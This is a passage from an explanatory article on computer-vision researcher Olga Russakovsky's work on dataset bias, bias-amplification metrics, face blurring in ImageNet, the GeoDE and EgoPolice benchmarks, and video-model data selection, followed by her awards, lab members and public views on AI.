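distance = gap between the centres of the two boxes ÷ √(area of person's box × area of object's box)

By this measure, the men were closer to the organ. The pictures showed that the men were usually playing it, while many of the women were just in the same room. A model trained on these pictures could learn to associate playing the organ with men.

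The score is a rough measure of distance. If a photographer steps back until everything looks half as wide and half as tall, the gap between a person and an object halves but each of their areas falls to a quarter, so the score doubles even though the person and object haven't moved. Any group that tends to appear smaller will therefore seem further from the objects around it. In COCO, women take up about half as much of the picture as men. If the same is true in OpenImages, size could explain part of a difference in "distance". However, Wang and colleagues separately checked that the score tracks interaction, and the pictures support the finding about the organ.

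Annotation can also introduce bias. OpenImages contains many people who are too small for anyone to judge their gender, and annotators had labelled 69% of them male, especially on sports fields. REVISE depends on such labels. *GELDA* (2023), a later tool inspired by REVISE, tries to avoid this limit by having AI models generate the labels. Users of REVISE also have to decide for themselves which skews matter, for instance whether a dataset should show occupations as they are or in equal shares.

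### Measuring how far a model exaggerates

REVISE examines data before training, while the 2021 paper by Wang and Russakovsky measures the bias a trained model adds. Jieyu Zhao and colleagues had introduced a measure of this "bias amplification" in 2017, but it could give the wrong result when a dataset contained many more people from one group than another.

The new measure compares two rates for each group, such as women, and each task, such as recognising painting. One is how often the task's label is true for the group, and the other is how often the model predicts it. If the group and the label go together in the data, a higher predicted rate counts as amplification. If they tend not to go together, a lower predicted rate does. The measure is the average over all pairs:

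BiasAmp = 1/(|A| × |T|) × Σ [y × Δ + (1 − y) × (−Δ)]

Here |A| is the number of groups, |T| is the number of tasks, and the sum runs over every pair of group and task. Δ is the change in rate, P(predicted T | A) − P(true T | A). The value of y is 1 if P(A and T) > P(A) × P(T), meaning the two occur together more often than by chance, and 0 otherwise.

Take the 80 pictures again, and suppose that a model predicts "painting" for 36 of the 40 women and 6 of the 40 men:

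- For women, the true rate is 30/40 = 0.75 and the predicted rate is 36/40 = 0.90, so Δ = 0.15. Women who paint make up 30/80 = 0.375 of the pictures, more than 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so y = 1 and the pair contributes 0.15.
- For men, the true rate is 0.25 and the predicted rate is 0.15, so Δ = −0.10. Men who paint make up only 0.125 of the pictures, so y = 0. The sign flips, and the pair contributes 0.10.

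The result is (0.15 + 0.10)/2 = 0.125. A model that reproduced the true rates would score 0, and one that reduced the skew would score below 0.

The paper shows how the older measure goes wrong with an example of two groups. In a group of 90 people, 30 have some label, and in a group of 30, 20 have it. The label is twice as common in the small group, but 30 of the 50 people who have it belong to the large group, so the older measure links the label to that group. If a model gives the label to everyone in the small group and nobody in the large one, the older measure returns −0.6, a large reduction in bias, while the new one returns +0.33, an increase.

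The word "directional" refers to a second improvement. When a model predicts both gender and objects, the person's gender can influence the object prediction, or the object can influence the gender prediction. For the second case the formula stays the same, but Δ becomes P(predicted A | T) − P(true A | T). Zhao and colleagues had found that a model trained on COCO exaggerated the link between men and keyboards. Wang and Russakovsky separated the two directions and found that the model predicted keyboards too rarely in pictures of men. The exaggeration came from its gender predictions, which were "man" for 78% of the keyboard pictures when the true figure was 70%. The simplest fix is to stop predicting gender, which few applications need.

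They also warn that such scores vary from one training run to the next, even when accuracy barely changes. Of 48 recent fairness papers they surveyed, 25 gave no margin of error.

The measure treats the data as the standard, so a model that copies an unjust pattern exactly scores a perfect 0. Wang and Russakovsky demonstrate this with COMPAS, software that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. It showed almost no amplification, yet its rate of false alarms differed widely between the two racial groups they compared. The measure therefore suits tasks in which the labels are facts, such as whether a picture contains a keyboard. The survey *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision* (2024) lists it as a refinement of the 2017 measure, and *DPA* (2024), which proposes another measure, uses its definition of direction.

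### Blurring the faces

Removing categories of people did nothing for those who appear elsewhere in ImageNet, in photographs of chairs or dogs, for example. *Large image datasets* (Prabhu and Birhane, 2020) focused on these people in a second critique of the dataset. Vinay Prabhu worked at UnifyID, a technology company, and Abeba Birhane was a researcher at University College Dublin. By their count, no image in ImageNet had the consent of the people shown. In the challenge's swimwear and underwear categories, they found voyeuristic photographs, some taken up women's skirts. They used reverse image search, which finds where else a picture appears online, to identify people in the images by name. Most were women, including teachers and doctors. They wrote that filtering the people categories had left serious problems "untouched".

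One remedy they suggested was to obscure faces, which the ImageNet team was already working on. In *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet*, Yang, Yau and colleagues (2021) ran Amazon's face detector, Rekognition, over all 1,431,093 images of the challenge. Workers on Mechanical Turk then corrected the boxes and added missing ones. Their corrections mattered for fairness as well as accuracy, because automatic detectors work less well on some groups and would have protected those people less. In 20 categories chosen for their difficulty, the workers cut false detections from 5.5 to 1.25 per 50 images and missed faces from 2.15 to 0.95. The detector had marked 32 human faces in 50 pictures of gorillas, and the workers reduced that to seven.

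The final count was 562,626 faces in 243,198 images, or 17% of the total. The researchers made one copy of the data with the faces blurred and another with grey boxes over them. They then trained 15 neural networks on each version, three times over, and tested each network on the same kind of images:

| Average accuracy | Original | Blurred | Grey boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First guess correct | 70.0% | 69.4% | 69.1% |
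| One of five guesses correct | 89.1% | 88.6% | 88.4% |

The loss was concentrated in objects that people hold or wear near the face. With five guesses allowed, accuracy fell by 8.9 percentage points for harmonicas and 8.7 for masks. With only one guess, accuracy fell by 12.8 points for Eskimo dogs and rose by 16.9 for Siberian huskies, though few of those pictures contain a human face. The two breeds look so alike that the networks' first guess between them is almost arbitrary, and the effect disappeared with five guesses.

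Many laboratories use ImageNet only for a network's initial training, before training it for another task, so Yang and colleagues tested four such tasks. Blurring for privacy made little difference to recognising objects, recognising scenes or detecting objects. Results for recognising facial features varied between networks but showed no consistent loss.

Yang and colleagues state that blurring faces does not guarantee privacy, because height or clothing can still identify a person. They did not test whether anyone could still identify the people shown. A reverse image search may also match the rest of a picture and lead to the unblurred original. The blurring covered the widely used challenge images, which the earlier filtering had not changed, but it does not affect copies already in circulation.

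Neither repair involved getting anyone's consent. The subject of a voyeuristic photograph never agreed to it, even if it is now blurred. Prabhu and Birhane wanted ethics boards to review image collections before anyone builds them, which is probably the only stage at which asking permission is practical. Lyons (2020), in *Excavating “Excavating AI”*, accused two of the critics, Crawford and Paglen, of exhibiting people's faces without permission. Michael Lyons had a stake in the argument because he co-created a face dataset that their essay criticises. The next year, a journal that had published the essay removed a figure over copyright and consent, according to *Correction to: Excavating AI* (Crawford and Paglen, 2021).

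### Awards, 2020 to 2022

Russakovsky won two awards in 2020 for combining research with outreach. The Anita Borg Early Career Award comes from the Computing Research Association, a North American body, through its committee on widening participation. It goes to a woman in computer science or engineering for significant research and for service, especially outreach to women, according to WIA Report's *Princeton’s Olga Russakovsky Honored by the Computing Research Association*. AnitaB.org gave her its Emerging Leader Abie Award. *Dr. Olga Russakovsky* lists her research on algorithmic bias and the founding of AI4ALL as the reasons.

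Princeton honoured her twice in 2021. Students newly elected to Phi Beta Kappa, an academic honour society, chose her for one of its two yearly prizes for undergraduate teaching. She also received the engineering school's Howard B. Wentz, Jr. Junior Faculty Award for her research and, again, for her work on AI4ALL.

In 2022 she received an NSF CAREER award, a grant for early-career researchers, for a project called "Overcoming bias in computer vision: Building fairer systems and training diverse leaders". That year she also won the PAMI Young Researcher Award, which is given annually for research alone to one or two people in computer vision within seven years of their doctorate.

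## Princeton, 2023 to 2026: new posts, recent research and views on AI

Russakovsky became an associate professor in 2023 and chair of AI4ALL's board in February 2024. According to Princeton Engineering's *Diversifying AI through data collection and career development*, she also played a key role in launching AI4ALL Ignite in early 2024. This online programme helps undergraduates develop their own AI projects, prepare for interviews and find paid internships. Princeton University (2025) lists her as one of the program chairs, who oversee paper selection, for the 2024 European Conference on Computer Vision (ECCV).

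In autumn 2024 the university opened the Princeton AI Lab, with Tom Griffiths, a professor of psychology and computer science, as director and Russakovsky as associate director. The lab is separate from her own group, the Princeton Visual AI Lab, and supports AI research in every field from engineering to the humanities. It offers seed money for new projects, postdoctoral fellowships and shared software engineers, according to Liu in *Tom Griffiths named director of new interdisciplinary Princeton Laboratory for Artificial Intelligence*. It opened with three research programmes, on large AI models, AI for science and engineering, and how AI systems relate to human minds. The university treats each programme as a kind of academic start-up that may grow, merge with something else or close.

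In January 2025 Russakovsky received the Presidential Early Career Award for Scientists and Engineers (PECASE), the US government's highest honour for early-career researchers. Princeton Engineering's *Three faculty members honored by the White House* reports that 400 researchers received it that year, including her Princeton engineering colleagues Kelsey Hatzell and Aleksandra Korolova. The NSF nominated Russakovsky.

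In January 2026, Russakovsky's profile on the Princeton computer science site listed her as on leave, without giving a reason. In September 2026, her home page listed her professorship and her posts at the AI Lab and AI4ALL, and did not mention leave. It is unclear whether the leave has ended.

### GeoDE: paying for photographs

The ImageNet repairs dealt with pictures that people had already put online for other reasons. For their next dataset, *GeoDE*, Ramaswamy, Lin and colleagues (2023) paid people to take new ones. Russakovsky was the senior author, and her Wentz award helped fund the work. Through a company called Appen, more than 4,500 people in Africa, the Americas, Europe, and East, Southeast and West Asia photographed 40 kinds of everyday object, such as stoves, dustbins and front doors. The object had to fill at least a quarter of the picture, and the photographers had to try to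 keep people out of it. The researchers own the copyright to all 61,940 photographs and have the photographers' explicit permission to use them for machine learning.

They tested CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches pictures with text. It named 85.8% of the European objects correctly but only 78.7% of the African ones. A model trained on ImageNet pictures scored lower overall, with a similar gap. For some objects, accuracy varied between regions much more than average. CLIP recognised 95% of stoves in the Americas and 67% in East Asia, and it sometimes misclassified Asian houses as religious buildings.

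Ramaswamy and colleagues then replaced about three quarters of the ImageNet model's training pictures with GeoDE photographs. Accuracy on other GeoDE photographs rose from 66.9% to 87.8%, but some of that gain may come from training and testing on pictures collected in the same way. The better evidence is a rise from 60% to 69% on DollarStreet, a separate collection of household photographs from 63 countries.

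Each GeoDE photograph cost $1.08, not counting the researchers' time. At that price, a collection as large as ImageNet would cost about $15 million. Commissioned photographs are therefore more practical for testing models and filling gaps than for replacing pictures from the web. GeoDE also has gaps, since most of its African pictures come from Egypt, Nigeria and South Africa.

### EgoPolice: testing AI on body-camera video

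American police officers record far more body-camera video than anyone can watch. Most departments delete it after 90 days unless an investigation needs it, according to Princeton Engineering's *AI tools can miss the mark on police bodycam footage*, published in September 2026. Some departments already use specialised AI tools to look for facial expressions, body movements or the use of force. In *EgoPolice* (2026), Max Gonzalez Saez-Diez, Jihoon Chung and colleagues built a benchmark to test how well general-purpose models interpret body-camera video. The two joint first authors were both from Russakovsky's group. She led the research, and the Princeton sociologist Brandon Stewart was another senior author.

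The benchmark contains 185 hours of publicly available police video from Washington, D.C., California, Illinois and Texas. A team of 33 students labelled clips lasting one second, ten seconds or one minute. They recorded whether an officer ran, handcuffed someone, drew a weapon or gave medical help, actions that matter to researchers who study police behaviour. The models had to classify the actions in a clip and answer multiple-choice questions about it.

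The best of the 12 models correctly identified what was happening in a one-minute clip about 77% of the time, and the worst 11%. Russakovsky attributes the errors to models learning from staged, clear and well-lit video, whereas body cameras produce grainy, shaky, blurry footage. An overall score can also hide poor performance on the events that matter most. Gonzalez Saez-Diez and colleagues found that even Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the strongest models they tested, had difficulty recognising when a weapon was out.

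Chung told Princeton Engineering that 77% would be decent for a task like naming dog breeds, but even 95% would be too low for police work. Gonzalez Saez-Diez explained that if a system fails in one case out of 20, people will question everything it reports.

Another reason is statistical, as an invented example shows. Suppose an archive has 10,000 one-minute clips, an officer draws a gun in 20 of them, and a model classifies 95% of clips correctly, whether or not they show a drawn gun. It flags 19 of the 20, but it also flags 5% of the other 9,980 clips, which is 499 false alarms. Anyone who takes a flag as proof of a drawn gun will be wrong 96% of the time. The model is much more useful if a person watches every flagged clip, because that person has 518 clips to watch instead of 10,000, though they will still miss the one drawn gun that the model didn't flag.

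Russakovsky said AI could cut reviewing time "by a hundredfold and more". In the example, the saving is about nineteenfold. To reach a hundredfold without missing more guns, the model would have to raise false alarms on no more than about 0.8% of the clips without a gun. The models in the study were far from that, so her figure seems to describe what a better system could do. She wants a person involved at every stage, with police reports to compare against the video, and the team is now working on how such a system might operate. Gonzalez Saez-Diez said that a model might point out a fight or a gun, but that deciding who is to blame is "a human problem, not a technical one".

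The models named in Princeton's article, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 and Qwen 2.5VL, date from 2025 or earlier, and their makers had released newer ones by the time of the conference. The results therefore don't fully support the article's statement that current models "have not substantially improved" on body-camera video. The researchers also did not test the specialised products that police departments buy, so the scores don't show how well those work.

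Police departments probably publish more video of serious incidents than of routine stops, so drawn guns may be rarer in a full archive than in the benchmark, which would make false alarms a bigger problem. The civilians in the published videos may not have agreed to help test AI, whereas GeoDE's photographers agreed to the use of their pictures.

### From recognising pictures to generating them

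Russakovsky was an author of four papers at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), according to Princeton University's list. Three concern systems that generate video, pictures or text. One of these is about getting more varied pictures from a text prompt. Another is about rewarding useful intermediate steps, as well as a correct result, in language models that run the same layers several times before they answer. In the fourth paper, Sanghyuk Chun and Russakovsky argue that multiplicity is unavoidable when a model combines pictures and text, since one picture can fit many descriptions and one description can fit many pictures. The ImageNet challenge had a simple version of this problem when a photograph labelled "strawberry" also contained an apple.

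*Motion Attribution for Video Generation* (Wu, Paschalidou and colleagues, 2026), the video paper the conference chose for a talk, examines which training clips a model learns motion from. Xindi Wu, one of Russakovsky's doctoral students, worked on it with researchers at the chip company NVIDIA. Their method, Motive, selects clips for fine-tuning, which is further training of an already trained model on a smaller set of examples.

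A video generator of this kind learns by removing noise. During training, the computer adds random noise to a clip, the model predicts the noise, and the error yields a gradient, a list of numbers showing how to adjust each of the model's parameters to do better. If two clips have gradients that point in the same direction, training on one should also help with the other. Motive therefore compares a "query" clip, which shows the desired motion, with each training clip:

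influence = (g_query · g_clip) ÷ (|g_query| × |g_clip|)

Here g is a clip's gradient. The score is 1 if the gradients point the same way, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposed.

On its own, this comparison mostly picks up appearance. If the query shows a ball rolling across a lawn, most of each frame is grass, and other clips of lawns will score well even if nothing in them moves. Wu and colleagues therefore use a tracking program to measure how far each point moves between frames. They convert the movement into a weight W between 0 and 1 and calculate the gradient from a weighted error:

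weighted error = average of W × (predicted noise − true noise)²

The still grass now counts for almost nothing, while the ball counts for a lot. They also correct for the number of frames, because longer clips otherwise ranked higher regardless of their content.

The researchers used 50 query clips, five for each of ten motions such as bouncing, rolling and floating. Every training clip received a vote from each query for which its score passed a cut-off, and they fine-tuned on the 10% with the most votes. They tried this on two versions of Wan, a video model that anyone can download, and measured "dynamic degree", a score for how much movement the generated videos contain:

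| Clips used for fine-tuning | Wan2.1 | Wan2.2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.6% | 42.0% |
| Random 10% | 41.3% | 41.6% |
| All | 42.0% | 45.3% |
| Best 10%, ignoring motion | 43.8% | 43.8% |
| Best 10%, chosen by Motive | 47.6% | 48.3% |

Training on a tenth of the clips can work better than training on all of them because the model learns the wrong thing from some clips. The lowest-ranked clips included nearly static scenes, shots in which only the camera moved, and cartoons, whose simplified movement does not carry over to realistic video.

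More movement isn't always better, so 17 people also compared pairs of videos. They preferred Motive's videos to the original model's in 74.1% of comparisons and to those from the model trained on every clip in 53.1%; the rest were ties or losses. Against the version that ignored motion, Motive won 46.9% of comparisons and lost 33.1%, so the weighting, the paper's main new idea, accounts for only part of the improvement. Wu and colleagues also report smoother motion, but the smoothness score stayed at 96.3% for one model and rose from 97.5% to 97.6% for the other.

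Computing the full scores for models of this size would take too much computation, so Motive shortens each gradient to 512 numbers and uses one level of noise. The resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.66 with one based on ten levels. That is probably good enough for choosing a useful tenth of the data, but too rough to measure exactly how much any one clip contributed.

### Students and collaborators

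In January 2026 the Princeton Visual AI Lab had ten doctoral students, two postdoctoral researchers and a senior researcher, Esin Tureci. Its website gave these posts for former members:

| Name | Time in the lab | Post listed in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Zeyu Wang | Doctorate, 2022 | Postdoctoral researcher, Stanford |
| Vikram Ramaswamy | Doctorate, 2023 | Teaching faculty, Princeton |
| Angelina Wang | Doctorate, 2024 | Postdoctoral researcher, Stanford; due to become an assistant professor at Cornell Tech |
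| Sunnie Kim | Doctorate, 2025 | Research scientist, Apple |
| Zhiwei Deng | Postdoctoral, 2019 to 2022 | Research scientist, Google |
| Yu Wu | Postdoctoral, 2021 to 2022 | Professor, Wuhan University |
| Ye Zhu | Postdoctoral, 2023 to 2025 | Assistant professor, École Polytechnique, Paris |

Most of them stayed in universities, and several younger members also went on to research. Dora Zhao, for example, wrote an undergraduate thesis on racial bias in image captions, completed a master's degree in the lab and began a doctorate at Stanford in 2023.

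Some former lab members still work with Russakovsky. Ramaswamy remains an associate, Zhu was first author of the 2026 paper on varied pictures, and Tureci co-authored the paper on language models. Her main recent collaborators outside computer science are the social scientists who worked on EgoPolice: Stewart and Jonathan Mummolo at Princeton, and Dean Knox at the University of Pennsylvania. Collaborators on the video paper included Jonathan Lorraine and Sanja Fidler of NVIDIA.

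### Her views on AI

Russakovsky gave her fullest public account of AI's benefits and dangers in the 2023 interview with Downey. She called AI "a beautiful, transformative and incredibly powerful technology" but added that "it can be massively misused". She thought AI could do a great deal of good if it became more transparent and accountable, and she wanted people to act quickly. She warned that inequality would keep growing if a homogeneous group held the power to build AI systems and profited from them.

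She said that nobody can build a system entirely free of bias, but that developers could "certainly do better" than they were at the time. Her own research supports both points. REVISE can find skews in a dataset, but people can reasonably disagree about which of them matter. GeoDE made recognition more accurate in every region it covered, but accuracy remained lower for Africa and East Asia than for Europe.

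She was less specific about regulation and did not propose a particular law in the interview. Downey's article describes a need for new laws and policies on datasets built from social media pictures, especially when companies use them for face recognition. Russakovsky said the AI4ALL camp asks its students whether someone who uploads a photo to Flickr has also agreed to its use in training AI.

She also told Downey that AI4ALL tries to dispel "some of the myths, hype and fear around AI", giving job losses and killer robots as examples. She worried that fear keeps people out of the field. She grouped two very different concerns together, since AI could displace many workers without any machine turning on people. She was talking about what newcomers hear about AI, and did not say how likely she thought a catastrophe was.

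Her later statements are more about what researchers should do. In 2024 she told Princeton Engineering that researchers had to engage with social questions while building their models, saying, "We have to step up." EgoPolice is a practical example. Stewart said one of its aims was to let police departments check general-purpose AI tools on body-camera recordings and find a tool's weaknesses before relying on it.
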